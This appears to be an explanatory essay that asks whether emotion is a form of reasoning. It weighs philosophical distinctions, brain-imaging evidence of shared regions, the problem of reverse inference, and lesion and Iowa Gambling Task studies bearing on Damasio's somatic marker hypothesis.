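# Whether emotion is a form of reasoning: shared brain regions and what counts as reasoning in a living system

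## The argument from shared brain regions and the terms it uses

Emotions are episodes such as fear, anger, disgust and joy. They usually involve a feeling, a change in the body and an urge to act, and they arise over things that matter to the individual. People reason when they use what they already know or believe to decide what is true or what to do. Western philosophers have mostly treated emotion and reasoning as separate, and often as opposed. Neuroscientists have since found that brain regions usually associated with emotion are active in thinking, and vice versa. Some people conclude from this overlap that emotion is itself a kind of reasoning, perhaps a high-level kind.

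Whether that follows depends partly on facts about the brain and at least as much on what "emotion", "inference" and "reasoning" mean. The history of those words explains some of the present confusion.

### Reason and passion before neuroscience

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Plato and Aristotle set the emotions, or passions, against reason and saw them as a source of irrational action. The Stoics and Immanuel Kant had an equally low opinion of emotions but disagreed about what they are. Kant considered an emotion a motivation foreign to the agent's rational self, while the Stoics considered it a judgement, usually a mistaken one about what is important. The Stoic view shows that a philosopher can classify emotion as thought and still think badly of it. Whether emotion is reasoning is a separate question from whether it is reasonable, because a poor inference is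 still an inference.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the idea of "the combat of passion and reason", which he described as a commonplace of philosophy and ordinary talk. He argued that reason cannot oppose a passion because it has no power of its own to motivate. It can only find the means to what a passion already aims at, which is why he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reason can still affect the passions indirectly. In Hume's example from the same section, someone longs for a fruit he supposes to taste excellent, and the longing stops when he is convinced of his mistake.

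Hume also separated calm passions from violent ones. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, he observed that a passion that has become a settled principle of action commonly produces no felt agitation but still directs conduct. He described strength of mind as the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent. A person who saves for twenty years to buy a house may seem to have overcome desire through reason, when in fact a calm desire has outlasted more violent ones. If Hume was right about this, the absence of felt emotion is poor evidence that conduct is guided by reason. Hume also thought reason and passion were closely connected but distinct, so a close working relationship between them does not by itself make them the same thing.

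### The parts of an emotion

An emotion has several components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's fear includes an appraisal (an evaluation of an event's significance for the individual) that the bear is dangerous. It also includes an unpleasant feeling, a readiness to flee (an action tendency), and bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure. The hiker's facial expression also changes, and attention fixes on the bear.

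Of these parts, appraisal looks most like reasoning. The psychologist Magda Arnold, who introduced the notion in 1960, proposed that people appraise events as good or bad, as present or absent, and as easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear comes from appraising something as bad, not yet here but possible, and hard to avoid. Richard Lazarus later used six dimensions, including who deserves blame or credit and how well the person can cope. Appraisal of this kind takes in information about an event, compares it with the person's goals and produces a judgment. A racing heart, by contrast, is not plausibly a conclusion drawn from premises.

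Theorists disagree about how appraisal relates to emotion. Many psychologists hold that it causes the emotion, while Lazarus counted it as both a cause and a part. Philosophers such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum followed the Stoics and identified the emotion with an evaluative judgement, so that being angry at someone is judging that the person has wronged you. If appraisal only causes fear, then showing that appraisal is inferential shows only that fear is a product of inference. Even if fear is a judgement, it may not be reasoning, because reasoning is the process of moving from premises to a conclusion, and a judgement is a state that a person can reach by reasoning or simply by looking.

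### The overlap argument

In its plainest form, the argument runs:

1. Emotion and reasoning use the same brain regions or networks.
2. Processes that use the same regions are processes of the same kind.
3. So emotion is a form of reasoning.

The psychologists Duncan and Barrett (2007) make the closest published argument to this one in *Affect is a form of cognition*. They reviewed anatomical and imaging work and concluded that no brain area is specifically "cognitive" or "affective". The network they describe for affect includes the amygdala and the ventral striatum, which researchers had traditionally called emotional, and frontal areas that researchers had called cognitive. One of these frontal areas is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the front of the brain, which is involved in valuation and emotion. They add that this network sends signals back to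 sensory areas, and through them affects what people consciously see, how fluently they use language and what they remember.

Duncan and Barrett's conclusion is weaker than the overlap argument's in two respects. First, it is about core affect, a bodily and neural state that feels good or bad to some degree (valence) and more or less activated (arousal). Core affect becomes the basis of an emotional experience when a person attributes it to some cause in the situation. Second, it uses the psychologist Ulric Neisser's definition of "cognition", which covers every process that transforms, reduces, elaborates, stores, recovers or uses sensory input. That includes seeing the edge of a table and remembering a tune, which few people would call reasoning. Duncan and Barrett themselves note that Neisser made his definition broad on purpose and that the field has since moved beyond it. The Stanford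 Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about "judgement". If the word is stretched far enough, the thesis that emotions are judgements becomes trivially true and doesn't explain what emotions are.

The numbered argument also has a logical gap. If both premises are true, emotion and reasoning are of the same kind, but that kind need not be reasoning. Reasoning could equally be a form of emotion, or both could be forms of some third thing, such as working out what matters to the organism. The argument needs a further premise that the common kind is reasoning, which evidence of shared brain regions cannot establish.

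The philosopher Joshua May faces a version of this problem in ethics in *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*. May accepts that inference and affect are entangled in the brain, and uses this to defend the view that moral judgement depends on reasoning. May also holds that blurring the line between reason and emotion does not favour the rival view that moral judgement rests on emotion. But May concedes that the scientific evidence leaves open whether the automatic processes involved are genuine inference or mere computation. This is a large concession, because the overlap argument is supposed to settle this sort of question.

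Premise 2 is doubtful in its own right. The tongue is used for both speaking and swallowing, and nobody concludes that swallowing is a form of speech. A defender might reply that a brain circuit, unlike a tongue, performs one characteristic operation wherever it is active. That may be true of some circuits, but the argument then depends on a shared operation rather than a shared location, and the defender has to explain what the operation is and why it counts as reasoning. One can also accept the overlap and keep the distinction. Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones (2015) agree that strictly assigning brain regions to emotion or cognition is misleading, but still point to psychological phenomena in which the two seem at least occasionally independent.

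### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The argument is appealing partly because people often make five related but different claims together, and evidence for one can look like evidence for another.

- Emotion shares tissue with reasoning. On Monday a woman works out whether she can afford the rent on a flat; on Tuesday she dreads signing the lease; some of the same brain regions are active on both days. The argument needs this claim, because it is premise 1.
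- Emotion influences reasoning. After a quarrel at breakfast, a man reads a colleague's curt email as an insult. Anger has altered his conclusion, much as tiredness or wine might have done, and tiredness is not a form of reasoning. The argument does not need this claim.
- Reasoning needs emotion. A shopper can list every point in favour of two varieties of apple but feels no pull towards either, and so never manages to choose. Perhaps all practical reasoning depends on feeling in this way. Fire depends on oxygen too, without oxygen being a kind of fire. The argument can do without this claim as well.
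- Inference produces emotion. A father knows that the last train has gone, sees that his daughter is not home, concludes that she is stranded and becomes afraid. His fear comes from an inference, but that does not make it one, and the argument does not rely on the claim.
- Emotion is itself reasoning. A woman grows uneasy while a friend explains where he spent the weekend, and her growing unease is her working out that his story does not hold together. The unease neither prompts the working-out nor results from it. This is the conclusion that the argument has to establish.

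The last two cases are hard for an observer to tell apart, and perhaps for the woman herself. She may have spotted the inconsistency first, without noticing that she had, and felt uneasy as a result. May thinks that full moral emotions such as compassion and disgust commonly work like this. For example, people who give up meat for moral reasons are apparently more likely to become disgusted by it than people who give it up for their health, which suggests that the disgust follows the judgement. May contrasts such emotions with "twinges of affect", which are small and often unfelt signals of significance that accompany all kinds of thinking. A twinge could be part of an inference even if a full emotion never is, so evidence about twinges does not necessarily apply to anger or grief.

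Emotion could also be a form of reasoning without sharing brain regions with other kinds of reasoning. Reasoning about faces and reasoning about numbers might use quite different regions, and both would still be reasoning. Shared regions are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for emotion to be a form of reasoning.

### Inference below the level of the person

An inference is a transition from one or more mental states or representations to another that is based on them. Accounts differ over what "based on" requires, and the strictest also require the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. Reasoning, in the narrower sense used here, is inference that the whole person or animal carries out in deciding what is true or what to do. May uses "inference" and "reasoning" more or less interchangeably, which makes it easier to count an automatic process in the brain as reasoning.

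Philosophers call a process person-level when the whole person or animal does it, and sub-personal when a part of its brain or body does. Concluding that a shop is shut because its lights are off is person-level. Combining the slightly different images from two eyes into one scene with depth is sub-personal, because the viewer sees the result but has no part in producing it. A person-level process need not be fully conscious. On May's account, someone can come to trust a date because of his demeanour without consciously recognising it as evidence that he is trustworthy, and the trust still belongs to the person.

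The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894) did most to extend the word "inference" to unconscious processes. He held that sensations are signs of objects, not copies, so the mind has to learn what they signify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes one of his examples. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose that there are two grains. If you then put the fingers together with one grain between them, the sensations in the two nerves may be the same as before, yet you suppose that there is only one grain, because you are aware of where your fingers are.

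In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture of 1878, Helmholtz described such a process as having the structure of a syllogism. Past experience supplies the major premise, which is a general rule. The person has long forgotten the individual experiences and may never have put the rule into words. A new sense impression supplies the minor premise, and applying the rule to it yields the perception. In the sand example, the rule would be roughly that touches like these, with the fingers in this position, come from a single object. By then Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference" because he did not want readers to confuse it with an idea of Schopenhauer's that he thought obscure and unjustified, but he kept the substance of his own idea. He said these were the elementary processes at the basis of all thought, though they lacked the certainty and refinement of scientific inference.

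His contemporary Ewald Hering disagreed. He thought the ability to see a single scene in depth was inborn, and the adjustments behind it were as automatic as a heartbeat. Both men accepted the same experimental results but differed on whether learning, and with it anything worth calling inference, had produced them. The same question arises for a flash of fear at a looming shape, which might reflect a rule learned from experience or a built-in response that involves no premises.

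Helmholtz's broad use of "inference" continues in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), where Laukaityte and Colombo define inference as a transition from incoming and current representations to an output representation that is open to rational evaluation and concerns information relevant to the organism. Their definition requires neither language nor consciousness, and they apply it to sub-personal systems and non-human organisms. They place merely causal transitions at one end of a continuum and conscious, verbal inference at the other. Paul Bello, commenting on their proposal, doubted that a continuum can accommodate the difference, because deliberate reasoning seems more flexible and involves a kind of agency that is missing when a sub-personal system makes a thought "come to mind". If Bello is right, showing that appraisal is inference in this broad sense would do little to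 support the claim that emotion is reasoning.

### Function and outward signs

There are two broad ways of deciding whether a process counts as reasoning, and philosophers and comparative psychologists dispute which should prevail.

A functional criterion counts a process as reasoning based on what it does with information and what role it plays. The hiker's fear might qualify under this criterion if it combined what the hiker sees, knows and wants, and changed when any of these changed.

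Under a marker-based criterion, a process counts as reasoning if it shows certain observable signs, such as activity in particular brain regions or a pattern of behaviour. The fear might qualify if a scan showed activity in regions that are also active when people solve problems.

Premise 2 of the overlap argument is a marker-based criterion, with brain regions as the marker. Markers can be good evidence, but researchers have to calibrate them. They do this by giving people tasks that already count as reasoning on other grounds, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and recording which regions are active. When the same regions are then active during fear, researchers cannot tell from the calibration whether the fear involves reasoning or the regions have more than one function.

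A functional criterion avoids that problem, but its result depends on how loosely one describes the function. In *What Is Sentimentalism?*, Kauppinen objects that May's defence of reasoning in moral thought relies on an overly broad notion of inference. The overlap argument faces the same objection if one defends it by describing the function loosely enough to include fear. The description "uses information to guide behaviour" covers the hiker's fear, but it also covers the reflex that narrows the hiker's pupils in bright light.

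## What brain imaging shows about shared regions

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that emotion and reasoning use the same brain regions or networks, comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of how active the cells in each part of the brain are. Researchers scan people during different tasks and look for places where the signal changes.

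### The case for integration

In 2015 the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argued in *Précis on The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* that researchers cannot sort brain regions into emotional and cognitive ones. He accepts "emotion" and "cognition" as labels for certain kinds of behaviour, but denies that they correspond to separate parts of the brain.

Some evidence suggested that emotion and cognition work in opposition, with one rising as the other falls. In 1998 Wayne Drevets and Marcus Raichle reported that blood flow in the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell while people did demanding attention tasks and rose while they did emotional ones. Blood flow in upper parts of the prefrontal cortex showed the opposite pattern.

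Pessoa points to cases in which activity in emotional and supposedly cognitive brain regions rises together, rather than one rising as the other falls. Erk and colleagues found that emotional distractions and heavier memory demands both increased activity in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, a supposedly cognitive area. Mobbs and colleagues had volunteers put one foot in a box while they watched a video of a tarantula that seemed to be in the same box. As the spider came closer to the foot, activity rose in an upper part of the prefrontal cortex that the older view had assigned to cognition.

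Pessoa explains the overlap by proposing that dealing with an emotional situation takes many of the same skills as an intellectual task. He imagines someone working on a problem in the laboratory when the background changes colour, warning that an electric shock may come within 30 seconds. The person has to remember the warning, switch between the problem and watching for the shock, and perhaps hold back an answer in order to brace for it. Psychologists call these abilities executive functions and usually treat them as typical of cognition. Because a frightened person also watches, remembers and plans, a scan of the whole episode picks up that activity along with the fear. This accounts for much of the overlap without requiring fear to be a form of reasoning.

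Some of the evidence for integration comes from single cells rather than whole regions. In an experiment that Pessoa cites, Kobayashi and colleagues recorded from cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember where to look. Some cells fired more for one direction than for the opposite one, and also fired more when the monkey could expect a reward. When a reward was expected, their firing indicated the remembered location more accurately. These cells combined information about memory and expected reward, though these are fairly different from reasoning and anger.

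The most systematic evidence of overlap concerns the cingulate cortex, a belt of tissue on the inner surface of each half of the brain. An influential account from 2000 divided the front of the cingulate into an emotional section and a cognitive one. Shackman, Salomons and colleagues (2011), in *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control*, tested that division by pooling 192 imaging experiments with about 3,000 participants. The experiments covered unpleasant emotion, physical pain and cognitive control, which is the ability to override a habitual response. In the Stroop test, a typical control task, people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring what the word says.

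Shackman and colleagues looked for clusters among the 380 locations of peak activity that the experimenters had reported. All three kinds of experiment produced a cluster in the same place, the anterior midcingulate cortex, which lies in the supposedly cognitive section. Experiments on unpleasant emotion were about equally likely to activate either section. The odds were nearly five to one that pain experiments would activate the cognitive section rather than the emotional one, although the older account would lead one to expect pain in the emotional section.

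This is good evidence against a strict division of the cingulate cortex, but Shackman and colleagues point out that pooled peaks cannot show whether emotion and control are separate in an individual person's brain, in individual neurons or over very short periods. The evidence also gives limited support to the overlap argument, because naming ink colours in a Stroop test does not involve drawing a conclusion from premises and so is not reasoning. Premise 1 is about reasoning, but much of the imaging evidence that people cite for it is about attention, memory and self-control.

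Many researchers think emotion and cognition are integrated in the brain. In the review *The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions*, Okon-Singer, Hendler, Pessoa and Shackman (2015) call the distinction between the emotional and the cognitive brain "fuzzy and context-dependent". In *Emotion Beyond Bias*, Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) describe emotional and rational processing as different configurations of shared neural machinery. Their article is theoretical and draws on a selection of the literature, so it is better evidence of current opinion than of how the brain works. Their description also leaves open whether any of the emotional configurations counts as reasoning.

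### Reasoning about neutral and emotional subjects

Goel and Dolan (2003), in *Reciprocal neural response within lateral and ventral medial prefrontal cortex*, used a task that is clearly reasoning. They scanned 19 volunteers who read short logical arguments and judged whether each conclusion followed from its two premises. Sixty arguments were about neutral subjects. One concluded that some policemen are competent because some policemen are detectives and all detectives are competent. Another 60 were about subjects that Goel and Dolan expected people to find upsetting or provocative, such as Nazis, child molesters and racial stereotypes.

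The two sets had the same logical forms. They also had the same balance of arguments whose logic agreed with common belief and arguments whose logic conflicted with it, because people find the conflicting ones harder to judge. In 40 further trials, the third sentence was unrelated to the first two, which gave Goel and Dolan a baseline for reading about a subject without evaluating an argument.

The volunteers did about equally well on both sets, judging 65.9% of the neutral arguments and 64.5% of the emotional ones correctly and taking roughly three and a half seconds over each. Compared with the baselines, neutral arguments produced more activity than emotional ones in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, while emotional arguments produced more in the vmPFC. After the scan, the volunteers rated how stirring they had found each argument. Higher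 ratings went with more activity in the vmPFC and less in the lateral region.

Activity in the vmPFC often drops when people concentrate on something difficult, and in this experiment it dropped less for emotional arguments than for neutral ones. The volunteers may therefore have put less effort into the emotional arguments. Goel and Dolan reply that speed and accuracy were the same for both sets, so the emotional arguments were not easier. That makes the effort explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people can reach the same score with different amounts of effort. Pessoa similarly argues that stronger activity in an imaging study may mean that someone is using a region more fully, using it less efficiently or trying harder.

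The emotions were also mild. On a scale from −5 (calm or dull) to 5 (tense or excited), the emotional arguments averaged 0.82. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what happens when people reason about unpleasant subjects than of what happens when they are furious or terrified.

Even so, it is a problem for anyone who wants to identify reasoning by its location. A researcher who took activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex as the sign of reasoning would have to conclude that the volunteers reasoned less about Nazis than about detectives, although they did the same task equally well.

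The vmPFC results give the overlap argument some support. In the baseline trials, when there was no argument to assess, emotional sentences did not activate the region more than neutral ones, so its response depended on the combination of reasoning and emotional content. But there are several possible explanations. The volunteers' feelings might have helped them reach an answer, or might have been a distraction they had to control. The scans do not show which explanation is right, or whether people need the vmPFC to reason about emotional subjects. Studies of brain damage can test that need more directly.

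### From an active region to a mental process

Reverse inference is concluding that a mental process took place because a brain region was active. For example, someone might see activity in a "reasoning area" during fear and conclude that the frightened person was reasoning. The more often that region is active when people are not reasoning, the less reliable this inference is.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A region is active in 80% of reasoning tasks and in 60% of other tasks. Before seeing the scan, you think there is a 50% chance that the person was reasoning. The scan shows that the region was active. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

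P(reasoning | active) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

If a brain region is active in 80 of 100 reasoning tasks and 60 of 100 other tasks, then 80 of the 140 tasks with activity, or 57%, are reasoning tasks. Seeing activity there raises the probability that a task involves reasoning only from 50% to 57%, even though the region is active in most reasoning tasks.

If the region were active in only 10% of other tasks, the probability would be 89%. With the original figures, someone who starts with only a 10% probability that a frightened person is reasoning would raise it to 13%. A second region with the same figures would raise the original 57% to 64%, but only if the two regions were active independently of each other. Regions in the same network tend to be active together, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

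This is a problem for the overlap argument, whose first premise is that supposed reasoning regions are also active in emotion. Unless one already assumes that emotion is reasoning, every finding that supports this premise raises the second percentage, the share of other tasks in which the region is active. So the better the evidence for premise 1, the less a shared region's activity indicates whether a person is reasoning.

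Shared regions are also very common. Pessoa and his colleagues used a large database of imaging studies to measure how strongly each region takes part in different types of task, which they call its functional fingerprint. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex that helps to monitor the state of the body, had one of the most varied fingerprints in the brain. Even a region next to the auditory cortex with a narrower fingerprint took part in emotion as well as hearing.

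One reason for this variety is that what a region does depends on which other regions it is working with. Pessoa's example is the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that popular accounts often describe as a fear centre. It exchanges signals with visual areas and affects what people see. It helps control bodily responses through its links to the hypothalamus and other deep structures. It is also connected to frontal areas that register how good or bad things are. You cannot tell which of these things the amygdala was doing just from knowing that it was active.

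Rewording premise 2 to refer to whole networks instead of regions helps only partly. Pessoa argues that a single network takes part in several kinds of behaviour, and that different networks can produce similar behaviour. The network version of the premise therefore has the same weakness as the region version.

A region may also contain groups of neurons that do different things. fMRI measures one signal for each small block of the brain, and each block contains many thousands of neurons, so two groups in the same block can look like one. Researchers can separate them more easily by recording from individual cells, as some have done in the prefrontal cortex of rats and monkeys.

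The overlap argument depends on the remaining possibility, that the region performs a single operation that emotion and reasoning both use. Shackman and colleagues propose such an operation, which they call adaptive control, for the anterior midcingulate cortex. They hypothesize that the region uses information about pain, threats and mistakes to influence what a person does when the best course of action is uncertain. That is at least close to working out what to do. But *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, a 2025 conference abstract by Yao, Liu and colleagues, including Shackman, still describes the empirical evidence for the idea as limited.

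### Different patterns in the same region

If pain, emotion and cognitive control all rely on one operation in a brain region, one might expect them to produce similar patterns of activity there. Kragel, Kano and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalizable representations of pain, cognitive control, and negative emotion in medial frontal cortex*. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a region was active, while Kragel and colleagues examined how the activity was distributed within it. Two tasks can produce the same overall level of activity in a region but distribute it differently.

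They combined scans of 270 people from 18 studies, with 15 people from each. Six studies were about pain, six about cognitive control and six about negative emotion. Each of these domains had three subdomains, with two studies apiece:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Pain | Heat, pressure on the body, pain in internal organs |
| Cognitive control | Working memory, selecting or stopping a response, dealing with conflicting responses |
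| Negative emotion | Unpleasant pictures, unpleasant sounds, social situations such as rejection |

The main strength of the design was the variety within each domain. If a researcher compares one pain task with one emotion task and finds different patterns, the cause may be the difference between a hot metal plate and a photograph. A pattern that appears with heat, pressure and internal pain is more likely to be related to pain itself.

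Kragel and colleagues calculated the correlation between every two people's patterns, for a total of 36,315 pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that two patterns matched perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. They then used a statistical model to divide the similarity into the parts that came from being in the same study, the same subdomain and the same domain. They did this for six regions on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

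In the vmPFC, the activity patterns of people in different subdomains of negative emotion had an average correlation of 0.047. The average was 0.012 between emotion and pain studies, and 0.007 between emotion and control studies. In the anterior midcingulate cortex, where Shackman and colleagues had found their overlap, pain had its own pattern. The average correlation was 0.129 between people in different pain subdomains, compared with 0.008 between pain and control and 0.011 between pain and negative emotion.

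These correlations are very low. That is partly to be expected, since Kragel and colleagues were comparing people whose brains were shaped differently and who had taken part in different experiments. The differences between the averages were statistically reliable, which is good evidence of some difference between emotion, pain and control in these regions. But the best model for the vmPFC explained only about 6% of the variation in how alike the patterns were, and the best model for the anterior midcingulate cortex about 3%. Those figures include the effects of study and subdomain, so the domains themselves explain less.

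The result for cognitive control was weaker. None of the six regions had a pattern that was common to all three kinds of control task and specific to control. When Kragel and colleagues searched with small spheres instead of whole regions, they found such a pattern near the border of the midcingulate cortex, but only at a statistical threshold not corrected for the number of places searched. They also reported strong evidence that no location carried patterns for all three domains. However, that test depends on the domain with the weakest result at each location, and because the results for control were so weak almost everywhere, the test was likely to indicate no three-way overlap.

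The control tasks were not reasoning tasks either. In one, people said whether the current item matched one they had seen a few items earlier. In others, they stopped a movement on a signal, or responded to one feature of a display while ignoring another that suggested the wrong response. Kragel and colleagues therefore showed that negative emotion differs from pain and from tasks of this kind, but they did not compare it with reasoning. That comparison would require a similar analysis with several kinds of reasoning task, perhaps including arguments like those Goel and Dolan used.

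Different patterns do not rule out a common operation. Kragel and colleagues say that different circuits might carry out the same computation on different inputs, as two calculators can both do addition. They count the different patterns as evidence only against a single neural mechanism for all three domains. One could still argue that emotion and reasoning share an operation, but shared brain regions would no longer be the evidence for it.

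### Close connections and different functions

Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones responded to Pessoa's précis in the same journal in 2015. They accepted much of what he said about the brain but thought he had neglected the level of the mind. They suggested that cognition is mainly about representing and judging, and that it transforms representations in ways that aim to lead from true starting points to true conclusions. Emotion and motivation are mainly about getting the organism to care about something and act on it, and they use bodily states and feelings to do this. Processes can differ in function in this way even when they are closely connected in the brain.

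Winkielman and colleagues argued that the distinction between emotion and cognition is useful because it lets psychologists ask why people fear things they know to be safe, or why some decisions look like justifications for an existing preference. These questions are harder to state if everything counts as cognition. The researchers also described evidence that some likes and dislikes need very little cognition.

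Their other main example was cognitive control. Inzlicht helped develop a theory that a conflict between goals causes a brief twinge of negative feeling, which focuses attention and gives the person energy to deal with the conflict. They cited experiments in which control weakened when researchers reduced the feeling, for instance by leading people to attribute it to something else. Winkielman and colleagues saw this as a reason to distinguish emotion from cognition, because calling the whole process cognitive would hide the feeling's contribution.

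Pessoa read the same example as support for integration, because feeling is an essential part of control in it. In his published response, he called their position defensible but doubted that the separation was necessary. He expected the question of which processes are emotional and which are cognitive to largely fade as researchers learned how the processes work together. He was also willing to let researchers call a process emotional if it is more directly linked to the state of the body, as long as they kept in mind how closely it is coordinated with other processes. Replying to a different critic, he asked how emotion could be unintelligent if it is part of cognition.

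That last question too quickly applies what is true of a whole to its parts. A twinge of discomfort can be essential to self-control without being intelligent, just as a smoke alarm can be essential to fire safety without knowing anything about fires. Whether the twinge is more than an alarm depends on what it does with information, not on whether it belongs to a larger system.

The proposal of Winkielman and colleagues separates emotion fairly well from reasoning about what is true, such as checking a proof, but less well from reasoning about what to do. Someone deciding whether to leave a job has to represent the options and judge them, but also has to care how things turn out, and the goal is to act. Emotions also seem to represent things as well as prompt action, since the hiker who fears the bear is in some sense taking it to be dangerous. Winkielman and colleagues say only that each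 kind of process "primarily" does its own job, which allows for mixed cases, and deciding what to do about a bear may be one of them.

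## What brain damage shows about emotion's part in reasoning

Much of the research on brain damage and emotion's part in reasoning is about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). This research began with patients who made terrible decisions although their intelligence seemed intact.

### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had a tumour the size of an orange near his nasal cavity. Surgery to remove it damaged his frontal lobe, mainly the lower and inner parts. According to May, Elliot remained intelligent in many respects but struggled with all kinds of planning and decision-making. He lost his job because he couldn't stay on task or manage his time, and his marriages failed. Tammy Myers, who injured a similar area in a motorcycle accident, reported that she often spent all day on the sofa because even deciding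 what to do next was agonising.

Patients like these can usually still say what a person ought to do in a hypothetical situation. Many also do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which people work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. They have trouble when they must make their own decisions on the spot. Damasio noticed that their emotional reactions were also impaired, and proposed that this was why they decided badly.

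His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Here is how it would apply to a man who once lost money on a friend's restaurant:

1. The loss upsets him. His stomach tightens and his heart races.
2. His brain links that bodily state to the kind of choice that led to it.
3. Years later, a cousin asks him to invest in a bar. As he imagines how this might turn out, his vmPFC helps to bring back some of the old state. His body may really change, or his brain may only represent the change, which Damasio calls an "as-if loop".
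4. The state marks the investment as bad before he has finished thinking about it. He may have a gut feeling, or he may notice nothing.
5. He drops the idea, or at least distrusts it, and thinks about his other options.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) quote Damasio's comparison of a negative somatic marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to "a beacon of incentive" in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They stress that markers assist thinking but don't replace it.

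The most disputed part of Damasio's hypothesis is the claim that emotional signals pass through the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats the hypothesis as a weakened version of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, which held that emotional feelings depend on feedback from the body. The review describes the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion as rather overwhelming. But a signal that stayed within the brain could still mark the investment as bad and fill most of the role Damasio proposes, so his broader idea that emotion helps guide decisions could survive without the claim about the body.

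### The Iowa Gambling Task

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to study the patients' problem in the laboratory. Players start with $2,000 in play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. They don't know when the game will end. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss.

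| Deck | Win per card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250, in several smaller losses | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, in one large loss | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, in several small losses | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, in one larger loss | +$250 |

Someone who chose at random would break even on average. Healthy players typically try all four decks and then move towards C and D. The patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing more from A and B.

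In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), Bechara, Tranel and colleagues measured the skin conductance of 7 players with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy players. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly. As they played, the healthy players developed a rise in the seconds before they chose from a bad deck, but the patients did not.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the same group tested whether this reaction comes before knowledge. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask players what they knew and felt about the game. They concluded that healthy players began to react to the bad decks and avoid them before they could say which were bad. These players had a hunch by about card 50 and a clear understanding by about card 80. Several patients also came to understand which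 decks were bad, but kept choosing from them.

### What the players knew

If the 1997 conclusion is right, players can recognize a bad deck by feeling before they work it out in any other way. That would partly support the idea that emotion is a kind of reasoning. But Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew.

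They gave the game to 40 students. Half answered the original questions, and their results matched the statistically reliable ones from 1997. The other half rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. In every round of questions, starting at card 20, most of this second group identified one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. They identified these decks more reliably than they chose from them. When they chose well, they could nearly always give estimates of wins and losses that justified the choice.

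Decks A and B look better early in the game, so the best decks so far are not always C and D. In a reply to their critics, Maia and McClelland (2005) therefore checked when players knew that C and D, the $50 decks, were the good ones. On every measure, at least 80% of players knew this by card 50. According to the 1997 account, players at that point were only starting to have a hunch.

This does not prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices, as Maia and McClelland acknowledge. They also didn't measure skin conductance, so they could not test whether bodily reactions came before or after knowledge. But their results allow a simpler explanation, in which players remember what each deck has paid, conclude that deck B is bad, and then become uneasy. The unease may therefore result from the inference and play no part in making it.

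In 2005 Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. They said its main support came from studies of patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired, and that the card game was additional evidence. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the bodily reaction, the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway did not react before choosing. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might prevent conscious knowledge from affecting either behaviour or the mechanisms that produce bodily reactions.

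Another possible explanation for the patients' bad choices is that they can learn which choices pay but have difficulty changing their behaviour when the payoffs change. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss of $1,250, so players have to give up a deck that has been paying well. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove the early advantage of decks A and B, patients with vmPFC damage did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues answer that people need a "stop" signal to change course, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. That might be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any signal to stop could then count as emotional.

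The meaning of the skin reactions is also unclear. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results. Tomb and colleagues designed a version in which the good decks varied most. Players reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks but still chose them more often. Damasio's group suggested that these reactions might be positive markers. But skin conductance can't distinguish a good feeling from a bad one, so it doesn't show what information, if any, the reaction gives the player.

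### How reliable the gambling evidence is

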